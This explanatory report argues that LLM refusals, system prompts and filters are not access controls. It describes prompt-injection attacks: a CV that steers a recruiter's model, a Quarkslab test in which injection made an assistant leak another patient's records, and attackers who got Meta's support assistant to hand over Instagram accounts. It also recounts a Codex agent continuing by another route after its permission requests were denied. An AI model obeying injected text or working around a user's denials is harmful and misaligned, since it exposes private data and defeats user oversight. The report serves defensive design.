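# When organisations mistake AI model safeguards for access controls

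## What a model safeguard does and what an access control does

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Many organisations now connect them to their own records and software, so that an AI assistant can look up test results for a clinic or change a delivery address for a shop. Vendors supply the models and the products built on them. An organisation that uses these models or products with its own data, staff or customers is called the deployer, and it has to decide who may see which records and who may order which actions.

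Computer systems have long used access control, a check in ordinary software that decides whether an identified person or program may read given data or take a given action. AI models come with built-in safeguards. The model declines some requests and usually follows written instructions about how to behave, and the vendor may screen inputs and outputs. These safeguards make bad outcomes less likely, but they don't check permissions, and a deployer who relies on them to keep patients from seeing each other's files may have no permission check anywhere in the system.

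### How the built-in safeguards work

A vendor trains a model to refuse by giving it many requests paired with the replies the vendor wants, some of which are refusals. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until a refusal becomes the likely continuation of any request that resembles those examples. The model has no separate step for refusing. The same computation writes a recipe or "I can't help with that", depending on the request's wording and language, the story around it, and the messages before it. For most deployers, this computation runs on the vendor's servers, separate from the clinic's login system. Any information the model has about who is asking usually reaches it as text, and a user can type false information.

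The system prompt is text that the application places before the conversation each time it calls the model. Developers use it to set a tone, describe the job and lay down rules, such as "only discuss the current patient". Nothing executes it, although it looks like a configuration file. The model reads it in the same stream of text as the user's messages and any documents, and predicts the next piece of text from the whole stream. David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that the model has no inherent way to tell instructions from data in that stream. Vendors train models to give the system prompt priority, which helps but still leaves room for prompt injection, where the model treats text in a message, document or web page as an instruction although its author had no authority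 to give one. In David C's example, a job applicant's CV can contain a sentence that the recruiter's model follows as if the recruiter had written it.

A guardrail filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks the user's message before the main model receives it (an input filter) or the model's reply before the user sees it (an output filter). It typically scores how closely the text resembles an unwanted category and blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text.

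The filter runs outside the model, so a block takes effect regardless of what the model writes. A system prompt lacks this advantage. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in the 2025 list of LLM application risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), recommends outside inspection for that reason. But a content filter checks only the text, and another patient's blood test looks exactly like the user's own. Improving the filter's accuracy will not help it tell the two apart unless someone also connects it to the login and the permission list.

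| Mechanism | Where it runs | What it decides on | What an error looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Inside the model | How the request reads | The model answers, or calls a tool, when it should have declined |
| System prompt | Nowhere by itself; the model reads it as text | How the model weighs the rule against everything else in its input | The model departs from the rule |
| Guardrail filter | In a separate program before or after the model | Whether the text resembles an unwanted category | Harmful text passes, or harmless text does not |
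| Access control | In the application, the tool or the database | Whether this identified requester holds this permission | A wrong or missing rule gives the same wrong result until someone corrects it |

### How access control works

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, collects more than a dozen official definitions of *access control*. The most common one defines it as a process of granting or denying specific requests to obtain and use information. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) still gives the best picture of how this works. Each thing that needs protection has a wall around it, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard needs a list of who may enter and a reliable way of identifying whoever is at the door.

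A clinic's software controls access in three steps. First, it identifies the requester. The patient logs in with a password, and the server opens a session, a server-side record that ties every later request to that patient. Second, it looks up the permission, perhaps in a table of which accounts may read which records. Third, it allows or denies the request, denying it if the table has no entry. Saltzer and Schroeder insisted that the system check every access to every object, a principle they named complete mediation. A single unchecked route to the records would let a requester bypass the other checks.

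*AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)*, a blog post of December 2025, applies these steps to a system that includes a model. One component evaluates the policy and produces a permit or a denial. Another enforces the result by restricting what the application can fetch. The application retrieves data and assembles the prompt only after these steps, so the model works from material that the requester was already entitled to see. According to the post, an access rule in the prompt usually means that enforcement is happening too late.

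Two older observations by Saltzer and Schroeder apply well to language models. They argued for starting from "no access" and listing the permissions, because a mistake in the list tends to lock out someone entitled to enter, and the operator soon hears the complaint. A scheme that starts from "access" and tries to recognise what to refuse, as refusals and content filters do, tends to fail by letting people in, which nobody notices in normal use. They also remarked that many computers of their day prevented mistakes well enough that a breach would probably be deliberate, but that it would still be wrong to say those computers provided security. Much the same is true of a well-written system prompt, which can prevent mistakes but does not provide security.

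Access control can still fail. Programmers write wrong rules, administrators grant too much access, thieves steal passwords, and Saltzer and Schroeder reported that testers had found unauthorised ways into a large number of general-purpose systems. The advantage is that an auditor can find a faulty rule in the code, and once a programmer has corrected it, rephrasing the request will not bring the fault back.

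### One request, two designs

A patient logs in to a clinic's website and asks its assistant for another patient's medical history. The assistant can fetch medical histories from the database by making a tool call, which is a request that software outside the model carries out.

In design A, the system prompt contains the instruction "only discuss the current patient", and the tool returns the record for whatever patient number the model supplies. If a user asks about another patient, the model usually declines. If it errs and calls the tool with the other patient's number, the tool connects to the database under the clinic's own account, which is allowed to read every record because the assistant has to serve every patient. The database recognises the account as authorised and returns the file, and the model puts it into the reply. Every component except the model has worked as intended,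 and the database's log shows nothing unusual, only the assistant's account reading a record.

In design B, the tool does not accept a patient number. When the model calls it, the tool takes the patient's identity from the login session, which the server keeps and the model cannot edit, and fetches that patient's history. If the model makes the same error and tries to fetch someone else's record, whether because it misread the request or because of a prompt injection, the tool still returns the logged-in patient's record. The reply may be confused or mislabelled, but the other patient's history never enters the model's input. The tool's restriction is an enforced boundary, a limit that holds whatever the model outputs.

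Quarkslab, a security company, tested both designs using Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. With no rule in the system prompt, the assistant gave out another patient's data on a plain request. After Quarkslab added a rule, the plain request failed but a prompt injection succeeded. The company then moved the check into the tool and went back to the weak prompt, and the injection failed. These are single demonstrations on an old model, so they give no failure rate, and a newer model would probably follow the rule more often. Design B's result does not depend on the model, because the tool performs the check.

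Quarkslab also showed a variant in which the tool still takes a patient number but compares it with the session and returns an error if they differ. That version is easier to extend to a doctor with forty patients or a daughter who manages her father's appointments, because the comparison can become a lookup in a table of permissions. With a blanket rule in a prompt, the model would either turn the daughter away or have to judge whether her story is true.

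The weakness of design A has long been called the confused deputy problem, in which someone can steer a component into using privileges that they lack themselves. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives a nearly identical example, a tool that is meant to read one user's documents but connects through an account that can read everyone's. It recommends carrying out each action in the context of the particular user, with only the permissions the task needs (least privilege).

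Design B has limits too. It doesn't stop the model from explaining a correct record wrongly, which is where the built-in safeguards are useful. It fails if someone else sits down at a computer where the patient is still logged in, or if the clinic later adds a search tool without the check. It also protects other patients better than it protects the one in the session. If that patient asks for a summary of a stranger's document, an injection in the document can still make the model retrieve the patient's own record, and if the model has an email tool, it could send the record outside the clinic. David C relays a rule for such cases from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger may not read the patient's record, so the record tool should be off while the model reads the stranger's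 document.

### Why a small miss rate is not small

Suppose a safeguard misses a fraction *p* of the attempts it ought to stop. It catches a single attempt with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, it catches all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and so the chance of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt to get past a safeguard has a probability *p* = 1% of succeeding (a round number, not a measured rate), the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50% after 69 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99.3% after 500. A safeguard ten times better, with *p* = 0.1%, lowers the chance after 500 attempts to 39%, but it reaches 99.3% again by 5,000. Improving the safeguard tenfold means that it takes roughly ten times as many attempts to reach the same chance of a success. That may be enough for a chatbot that should avoid rude jokes, but it probably isn't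 for medical records, where one success is a reportable breach.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can understate or overstate the risk. Attackers learn from each failure and change the next attempt, which raises the miss rate over time and makes the formula's estimate too low. But many attempts are near-copies of each other, which makes the estimate too high. Suppose 1% of phrasings always get through and the other 99% never do. The average miss rate is still 1%, but someone who picks a phrasing at random and repeats it 500 times has a 1% chance of success, not the 99.3% the formula gives. However, anyone who finds a working phrasing can use it on every record in the database.

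Defenders can also cut *n*. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts and advises watching for failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack early. Rate limits also help, although OWASP classes them and monitoring as ways to reduce the damage rather than as prevention.

Passwords also face repeated guessing, but the risk can be calculated more reliably. Saltzer and Schroeder counted 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, which is enough to protect against a person typing at a terminal but not against a machine that tries a million a second. Nobody can count the ways to phrase a request for a medical record. Design B's security doesn't depend on how many phrasings someone tries. If the check is correct, it denies the five-hundredth request just as it denied the first, and if the check is missing, the first request succeeds.

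The formula also applies when there is no attacker. Suppose the clinic's assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day, and one in a hundred includes an innocent request that points to the wrong file. A patient mistypes a number, two patients share a name, or a son asks about his mother's results without having permission to see them. That makes 600 such requests in a thirty-day month. At a 1% miss rate, the clinic should expect about six wrongful disclosures a month, and the chance of a month with none is roughly one in four hundred. A team that looks only for attacks may not notice these disclosures.

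OWASP also lists invented or mistaken output from benign prompts, alongside prompt injection, as a common trigger of damaging actions. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that, for its 2026 list, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and compared them with a vote among practitioners. Misinformation, which covers confident wrong output that drives a decision or a tool call, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clear-cut cases reach the databases. That is plausible but hard to test, and such databases include only what people notice and report, so the counts are weak evidence of how often anything happens. They do suggest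 that practitioners worry too little about plain error.

### What the official guidance says

OWASP says in its 2025 entry on system prompt leakage that the system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control, and that privilege checks "must not be delegated to the LLM", whether through the system prompt or by any other route. The checks have to be deterministic and auditable, and current models don't meet that requirement. OWASP gives the example of a banking chatbot whose system prompt contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000. It locates the fault in the application's reliance on the model for authorisation, rather than in the possibility that a customer might extract the prompt and learn the limit. If the payment system enforces the limit, a customer who knows it still can't exceed it.

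The 2026 edition renamed the entry Hidden Context Exposure and widened it to cover everything the model reads and the user does not see, such as tool descriptions and retrieved policy text. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced with OWASP, says hidden context should not be the "sole" control for authorisation. This is softer than the 2025 text and could be misread as saying that a prompt plus a filter is enough. But the rest of the edition tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled.

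The NCSC post gives similar advice by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into a form field meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. David C warns that developers who know this history expect a similar fix for prompt injection. There may never be one, because the model has no separate channel for data. Training, marking untrusted text and detecting known attacks all make a successful injection less likely, but he advises being wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

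He therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker who can influence the model can do anything its tools can do, and to put their effort into deterministic limits on those tools. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may be a poor use of a language model. In August 2026 the NCSC published interim advice on agents, which are models that act through tools as well as writing text, after several incidents of unsanctioned or unintended activity by AI models. DIGIT reports that the NCSC warned against relying solely on models' built-in safeguards, which offer a baseline of protection but which people may bypass. In Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google likewise tells app developers not to rely on the model alone to decide whether an action is allowed, and to have the backend authorise every request.

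### The trouble with "guardrail"

Much of this guidance to deployers uses the word "guardrail", which has no settled meaning. People use it for trained refusals, rules in a system prompt and filters. A single OWASP entry uses "guardrails" first for restrictions written into the system prompt, which an attacker can work out by watching the replies, and then for an independent system outside the model, which OWASP recommends as the better alternative. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training company's account of the 2026 entry, applies the word to response filtering, output validation and "middleware checks". Middleware is software between the application and the systems behind it, and a check there may well be a true permission check.

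When a vendor tells a clinic that "guardrails prevent the assistant from showing one patient's data to another", the vendor could be describing either design A or design B. To tell which, the clinic would have to ask what program denies the request, and whether that program checks the login against a list of permissions or only reads the text.

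## What surveys and interviews show about deployers' beliefs

No published survey or interview study appears to have asked people directly whether they treat refusals or system prompts as permission checks. A study could do so by putting the clinic's question to deployers, asking which program would deny the request if the model tried to fetch a record that the user may not see. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of security managers, many of them paid for by security companies, and from a few academic studies of developers. These asked which controls people use, how confident they are and which products they have bought, so any conclusion about whether deployers mistake built-in safeguards for access controls is an inference.

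### The controls that deployers name

In autumn 2026 the security company Illumio published a survey in which 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets named their two main controls for AI. Zorz reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) that guardrails, outside containment and human oversight came near the top. Explicitly defining what an agent is permitted to do came last, chosen by a quarter of respondents. Zorz describes guardrails as "the instructions and constraints built into the AI itself", which would cover trained refusals and system prompts. On this reading, more deployers rely on built-in safeguards than on explicitly defined permissions.

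The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents could choose only two controls, so a company with more had to leave some out, and a company that chose guardrails and containment may have an enforced boundary as well as a built-in safeguard. If every respondent chose exactly two, the shares add up to 200%, so a lowest share of 25% means the list had at most eight options. With six options, the average share would be 33%, so the least popular control may not be far behind the others.

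The word "guardrail" is ambiguous here too. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice president, told Zorz that a company's chief information security officer (CISO) owns "the guardrails, including what the agent can access". Unless the questionnaire defined the term, a respondent who uses it as he does would have ticked "guardrails" to mean access limits, and Illumio would have counted that answer as referring to the model's own instructions.

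*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) also reports that 69% of the same respondents thought limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. So at least 44% of the sample agreed with the principle but did not name permitted actions as a main control. Illumio treats this as a gap between belief and practice, but containment, which ranked near the top, also limits what an AI system can reach. About a quarter of respondents (26%) said they were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision. A model that does this edits the list that an access control depends on, although respondents who are comfortable with the idea may not have set it up.

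Coding agents often ask developers for permission before changing a file or running a command. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The researchers work at universities and have no product to sell. Of those 107 respondents, 54 (50.5%) said they set guardrails "through configuration or skills" before the agent starts. A configuration setting can be an enforced boundary, for instance if it confines the agent to one folder. A skill is a set of written instructions that the agent reads, and nothing forces it to follow them. The survey put both into one category, so it doesn't show how many of the 54 had an enforced limit. The researchers took their answer options from the interviews, so practitioners may not separate the two either.

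One interviewee's experience comes close to the mistake this report describes. While debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the interviewee refused several permission requests. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued in another way, and the interviewee felt it had worked around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent may find a permitted alternative after a denial. The interviewee had meant to rule out a whole approach, but a denial in such a tool may block only one action, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limit.

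Other answers suggest that developers do see the difference. When asked what made them more likely to grant a permission, 82.2% chose a controlled or isolated environment and 81.3% chose a clearly bounded scope. Fewer chose trust in the tool or vendor (57.0%) or safeguards on risky actions (55.1%). Most also sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. The researchers recruited volunteers through contacts, Reddit and social media, so people with strong views on permissions may be over-represented.

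System prompts are evidence of deployers' practice rather than their beliefs. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) collected 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, mostly leaked or reconstructed, and used simple text matching to find 4,725 lines with emphatic words such as NEVER or MUST NOT. Of these, 639 concerned the use of tools, 478 concerned files and code, and 56 concerned harmful content. So companies that build AI products write many of their strictest operating rules into text that does not itself enforce them. The counts don't establish whether ordinary software also enforces these rules, and many of the lines about tools presumably explain how to call them rather than forbid anything. Patsakis and colleagues call the system prompt "the main control mechanism available to product teams", which a hurried reader could take to mean access control.

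### Confidence without least privilege

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research firm, asked about permissions more directly in a survey for Cequence Security. The sample was 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents (Cequence Security, *New Cequence & EMA Research*). *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents did not hold more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents least-privilege access.

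If both figures cover the whole sample, many of the confident respondents cannot have been using least privilege. Suppose that every organisation with least privilege was also confident, which makes the overlap as large as it can be. The confident organisations without least privilege then make up

94% − 32.7% = 61.3%

of the sample, or about 124 of the 202. The share can't exceed 67.3%, because that is everyone without least privilege. Somewhere between 61% and 67% of these leaders were therefore confident in a limit that their own organisation had not set.

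This belief about access control is mistaken or at least unsupported, but the two answers don't show that it rests on the model's good behaviour. A leader might think that a yearly review of permissions is enough, or that the agent needs its broad access. The phrase "at least somewhat confident" also groups people who have serious doubts with people who have none. Cequence drops the qualification in its headline and reports that 94% of enterprises trust that their agents aren't over-provisioned. Some organisations were only evaluating agents, so a few may have had nothing in production to restrict.

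EMA also found that 34.2% evaluated an agent's authorisation when it tried to act, while the others relied on standing permissions, periodic reviews or inherited access. A standing permission is still an access control, though it may be far too wide. EMA's author, Christopher Steffen, says the gap is "between what's written down and what's enforced". The clinic's design A has no such gap, because the database enforces exactly the permissions the clinic wrote down for the assistant's account, but those permissions give the assistant too much access.

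Fewer respondents claim visibility into their AI systems when the question is more specific. In Illumio's survey, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,253 security and IT professionals that the security company Netskope supported, found that only 6% had complete visibility into AI use. This is probably consistent with Illumio's 84%, because another 45% reported partial visibility and 35% minimal, so 86% had at least some. In a survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders for the data security company Rubrik, 23% reported full visibility into their agents. According to Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps*, Rubrik's report describes even that figure as a likely overestimate.

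Survey answers also depend on the respondent's role. The training organisation SANS asked leaders and practitioners the same question, whether they had a formal programme for managing AI risk, and 50% of leaders said yes, compared with 36% of practitioners. Illumio and EMA both surveyed decision-makers, so their confidence figures may well be higher than those the engineers who connect the agents would have given. Salerno and colleagues found a similar gap between survey and interview answers. In their survey, 73.0% claimed to fully understand how agents behave, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain their answers, described partial understanding or none.

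### What a missing product shows

The news site VentureBeat asked 100 technical decision-makers whether their organisation had "purchased and implemented dedicated solutions for prompt filtering and abuse detection", and 34.7% said yes. The rest said no or couldn't confirm it. (A few people probably skipped the question, since 34.7% of 100 isn't a whole number.) VentureBeat infers that the organisations of respondents who didn't say yes rely on default model safeguards, internal policies or user training.

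VentureBeat didn't ask respondents what they relied on. A company that had written its own filter would answer no, because it had bought nothing. A clinic with design B and no filter would also answer no, although its tool checks permissions. A clinic with design A could buy a filter, answer yes, and still have nothing to stop one patient from seeing another's record. The answers therefore don't show which deployers have permission checks. VentureBeat concedes that the data can't explain the low adoption. It lists a belief that existing safeguards are sufficient as one possible reason, alongside budgets, competing priorities and immature deployments.

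A larger survey weakens the inference further. In *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report*, Zeltser (2026) describes how he and Sounil Yu surveyed more than 300 security professionals about how their organisations secure AI. The organisations most often used general-purpose security tools and processes they already had, followed by features built into AI and cloud providers' products, controls they had built themselves, and lastly AI-specific security products. A company without a dedicated filter may therefore still have login systems and permission tables it has used for years, although Zeltser warns that these may not cover everything an agent does. The credentials agents use were among the assets least likely to have controls of their own.

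A Cybersecurity Insiders survey came closer to measuring reliance on vendors. For AI traffic between machines, 28% of respondents said they relied entirely on the vendor's platform security without verifying it independently, and another 36% couldn't see that traffic. But a vendor's platform may include real permission checks as well as filters and refusals, so some of the 28% may have an enforced boundary they never verified. The survey also found that 31% enforce their AI policies mainly through written rules that rely on employees to comply. Rules in a system prompt have the same weakness, but because the survey figure is about rules for employees, it isn't evidence of what respondents believe about models.

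Two other answers in that survey suggest that people can also overlook an access control they already have. Cybersecurity Insiders reports that 29% of organisations gave their AI tools read-only access to internal systems, but only 9% said they could prevent a risky action, such as an agent deleting a code repository, before it happened. An agent with read-only access to a repository can't delete it. If both questions went to everyone, at least 20% of the sample had a permission limit that rules out that action but didn't give the full "yes". Some of them may have answered "partially". The wording may explain the rest, because a "yes" meant having "inline prevention", a term for products that intercept traffic. Respondents thinking about which products they had could easily forget about permissions.

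### Developers who work alone

The most relevant interviews come from China. In *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 independent developers for about 40 minutes each. The developers had built and released AI agents on their own initiative, alone or in small teams, and only one had a background in security or privacy. They accepted responsibility for security in principle, but 10 of them shifted some of it to platforms, model providers or users, and 9 put off security work until the product had grown or faced a concrete threat. One said that problems on a platform's or cloud provider's servers were that company's responsibility, and assumed that the major platforms were secure by default.

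Of the beliefs reported in these studies, that assumption probably comes closest to mistaking a vendor's safeguards for one's own access control, though it is not very close. Much of what the developers said about responsibility concerned where user data goes and who looks after it, and a person can expect a large vendor to store data safely without believing that its model checks permissions.

Only one developer mentioned prompt injection without being asked about it, and compared it to attacks on databases. David C warns that this comparison can lead people to expect a similar fix. Spontaneous mentions show what came to mind rather than what the developers knew. Eight recognised that a user could craft prompts to extract an agent's instructions or private knowledge, and one had watched a viewer's comment take control of a digital presenter. The developers worried mostly about invented facts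 and harmful output. Those worries are reasonable, and the clinic's six wrongful disclosures a month would also come from ordinary errors. But focusing on what the model writes draws attention away from what it can access.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 21 of the 28 developers rarely looked at formal documentation, such as privacy policies, before connecting a third-party service. One said they would need the service whatever was in the document, so it is unclear whether a better document would have changed anything. The finding doesn't show that the developers also skipped technical instructions about permissions, because the example given is privacy policies.

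Ten of the developers nonetheless used fixed workflows, which hold an agent to a set sequence of steps, because they distrusted the agent's reliability. If ordinary code controls the sequence, the workflow is an enforced boundary, although the developers adopted it to guard against errors rather than attackers.

The study gives a poor estimate of how common such views are in large companies. The researchers excluded people who built agents for companies. A bank, for example, has security staff, purchasing rules and lawyers who may read the documents that a lone developer skips. The participants were volunteers, recruited mainly through the social networks Rednote and WeChat, and they described their own behaviour from memory. Zhang and colleagues think volunteers may be more engaged than the average independent developer. If so, awareness among the others could be lower. The findings may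 apply better to company employees who are not developers. Zeltser notes that these employees now use AI to produce software, often outside the process in which the company's security tools run. An office manager who connects an agent to a shared mailbox has roughly the same training and support as Zhang's interviewees, but handles more sensitive data.

### What the sponsors sell

The Illumio, Cequence and Netskope surveys each found a gap that the sponsor's products are meant to fill. Illumio sells tools that divide a network into small zones and restrict traffic between them, and its AI survey found that companies do too little to limit what AI can reach. The company calls itself "the breach containment company" in *Lateral Movement in Cyberattacks Continues to Evade Detection, Exposing Critical Visibility Gaps* (2025), an announcement of an earlier survey. Cequence sells protection for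 applications and agents, and EMA's report for it recommends checking an agent's authorisation at the moment it acts. Netskope sells real-time inspection of cloud and AI traffic, and the report it supported concludes that AI security requires "cloud-native inline enforcement".

The answers may still be true despite the sponsors' interest, and some do little to promote the sponsor's products. Only 27% of Illumio's respondents, for example, said that frontier AI had made dividing up the network more important. But sponsors can influence which questions are asked and which results are headlined, and a report may describe a result differently from the question asked. Cybersecurity Insiders asked how investment in AI security controls would change over the *next* 12 months, then reported that 90% had increased their spending *this year*. Security managers may also have a reason to report gaps,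 since gaps support requests for budget.

Cybersecurity Insiders reports a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. The same formula gives about 7 points for EMA's 202 respondents and about 10 for VentureBeat's 100. These margins cover only the chance error in drawing a random sample. The wording of a question can affect results far more, as the visibility figures of 84% and 6% show.

### Not knowing, or not having the time

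Nandakumara attributes Illumio's results to companies putting off restrictions, not to their mistaking one control for another. He told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. Companies therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but rarely get round to it.

Much of the evidence fits this account. In Illumio's survey, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. People who thought the built-in safeguards were sufficient would be unlikely to say this. Rubrik found that 86% expected agents to outpace their organisation's security guardrails within a year. Zeltser's respondents worried most often about agents' credentials and the data flowing through agents, two of the assets they were least likely to have protected separately. In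 a March 2026 survey of 302 respondents by the consulting firm BCG and the research network GLG, 17% had "guardrails for agent actions" in use and another 65% were piloting or considering them. BCG's phrase may well include permission checks, so these figures show that respondents intended to limit agents but not how they would do it.

When Cybersecurity Insiders asked what stood in the way of better security, 34% of respondents named business pressure to adopt AI quickly, 25% a lack of skills, 21% old tools that can't interpret AI-specific threats, and 14% budget. These answers support the same account only weakly, because people who wrongly trust a safeguard wouldn't list that trust as an obstacle.

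Behaviour under pressure is more convincing evidence. One developer who spoke to Salerno and colleagues described having three hours to deliver something and testing whether the agent's output worked without reading any of it. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of security operations staff, found that participants relied on commercial cloud models even though they recommended running models on their own premises to prevent leaks.

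The available tools are also awkward to use. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 56.1% of respondents wanted finer-grained control over permissions or resources. The paper cites Michael and Roesner's comparison of five commercial agents, which found that users often had to choose between the tiring task of approving actions one by one and letting a language model decide which actions to permit.

Lack of time doesn't explain EMA's result, however. A leader who knew that the company's agents had too much access, but hadn't yet reduced it, ought to have said they were not confident. At least 61% of the sample said they were confident even though they didn't use least privilege. Some may have wanted to make their department look good, but that is unlikely to explain all of them. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that, of 113 CISOs, 66% had a dedicated AI policy and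 71% had not tested their AI systems at all. Someone who has never tested a safeguard may accept that it can fail without knowing how often it does.

Better tools would not solve the problem by themselves. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that the participants had written in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model, and people explicitly approved most of the overreach as it happened. The participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was already working.

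Most of the security staff who answer these surveys probably know that a model's safeguards have limits, whereas many of Zhang's independent developers had hardly thought about it. There is much less evidence about the managers and engineers who connect an agent to a company's data and choose the account it uses. In Zeltser's survey, the CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared the job with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation hadn't yet decided who was accountable. In such a company, the person who understands the limits of a model's refusals may never see the permissions someone else has given the agent.

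## Instagram accounts taken over through Meta's AI support assistant, 2026

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and develops AI models, built an AI support tool for people locked out of their accounts. In spring 2026, attackers used it to take over thousands of Instagram accounts. The tool could start a password reset, and no software made sure that the person asking controlled the account.

### From launch to takeover

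Users had long complained of account theft on Meta's platforms. Forty-one attorneys general had already asked the company to review how it protected accounts, because users who struggled to get help from Meta were turning to them, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). In December 2025, Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* promised faster account recovery, with "simpler verification", better recognition of a user's usual device and location, and an optional selfie video as further proof of identity. Meta was also testing an AI support assistant on Facebook.

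In March 2026 Meta launched the assistant on both platforms to resolve account problems "from start to finish", including password resets (Meta, 2026). It also began offering the assistant to people who couldn't log in, in selected cases in the United States and Canada. In the launch post, Meta credited a different AI system with preventing an account takeover after it detected a new location, a changed password and an edited profile.

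Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, report that hackers discovered the flaw that same month. The hackers got the support tool to attach their own email addresses to other people's accounts, which let them reset the passwords. Some wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. Two of the stolen names reportedly had a combined market value of more than $1 million, according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*.

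The takeovers became public on the last weekend of May. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that hackers had briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's chief master sergeant with pro-Iranian images. The Obama account is the best-known example, but it may not belong to this case, because Meta confirmed the hack but disputed that it was done through the AI support assistant, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

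On Monday 1 June Andy Stone, Meta's vice-president of communications, said the company had resolved the issue. The next day more users reported losing their accounts. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* relayed claims, made in a Telegram channel, that Meta had only removed a button from the app, leaving the service behind it reachable. Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, reported losing a secondary account after the announcement.

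Some of these reports may have an innocent explanation. Stone had said that people might receive password-reset notices while Meta secured their accounts, so a user whose password changed unexpectedly may have been seeing the effect of that work. Usernames still on sale after the fix could have been stolen before it. But neither explains accounts lost after the fix. The Decoder mentions a separate method, through Facebook's recovery process, that reportedly still worked and could account for some of those losses.

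The date of the fix is uncertain. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta says it discovered the attacks on 31 May and disabled the tool the same day. The Decoder reports an emergency fix on the evening of 29 May, two days before Meta says it discovered the attacks.

### The check that was missing

In the clinic's design B, the tool takes the patient's identity from the login session. Someone who is locked out has no session, so before the recovery software changes an email address or sends a reset link, it has to establish in another way that this person controls the account. The table lists the checks in a sound recovery process and what happened with each one in the Instagram case.

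| Stage | What the software should establish | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Which account the person wants to recover | Worked, though anyone can supply a username |
| Risk signals | Whether the device and location look familiar | Gave weak evidence, because others can match a location |
| Proof of control | That the requester controls the account, for instance by returning a code sent to the address already on file | Missing |
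| New address | That the requester can read mail sent to the new address | Worked, but proved nothing about the account |
| Password reset | That the link goes only to an address that has passed the earlier checks | The link went to the address the requester supplied |
| Login | That the requester has the second factor, if the owner has set one up | Stopped the attackers, by most accounts |

Several reports describe the system sending a one-time code to the new address. The code only confirmed that the requester could read their own mail, though to an honest user it would have looked like an identity check. Location was little better as proof of identity, and Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* infers that the assistant relied on it when deciding whether to help. The Decoder also relays a claim that forged selfie videos passed Meta's automated identity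 check when the system asked for one. If that claim is true, the video check had the same weakness as a guardrail filter, since both judge how closely something resembles an example.

Meta says the system should have rejected any email address not already associated with the account. That rule would protect people who have only forgotten a password, but it would shut out the people who most need a support agent, those who have lost access to their old mailbox or whose hijacker has already replaced the address. They need some other proof, such as a notification to a device Instagram has already verified, which The Decoder suggests, or a staff review. A waiting period with a notice to the old address would give the owner time to object but keep honest users locked out for longer.

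An AI assistant can still help by explaining the options, collecting documents and passing them on. But the program that changes the address should check for a record on the server that the proof succeeded, and refuse if there is none. The assistant should not be able to write that record.

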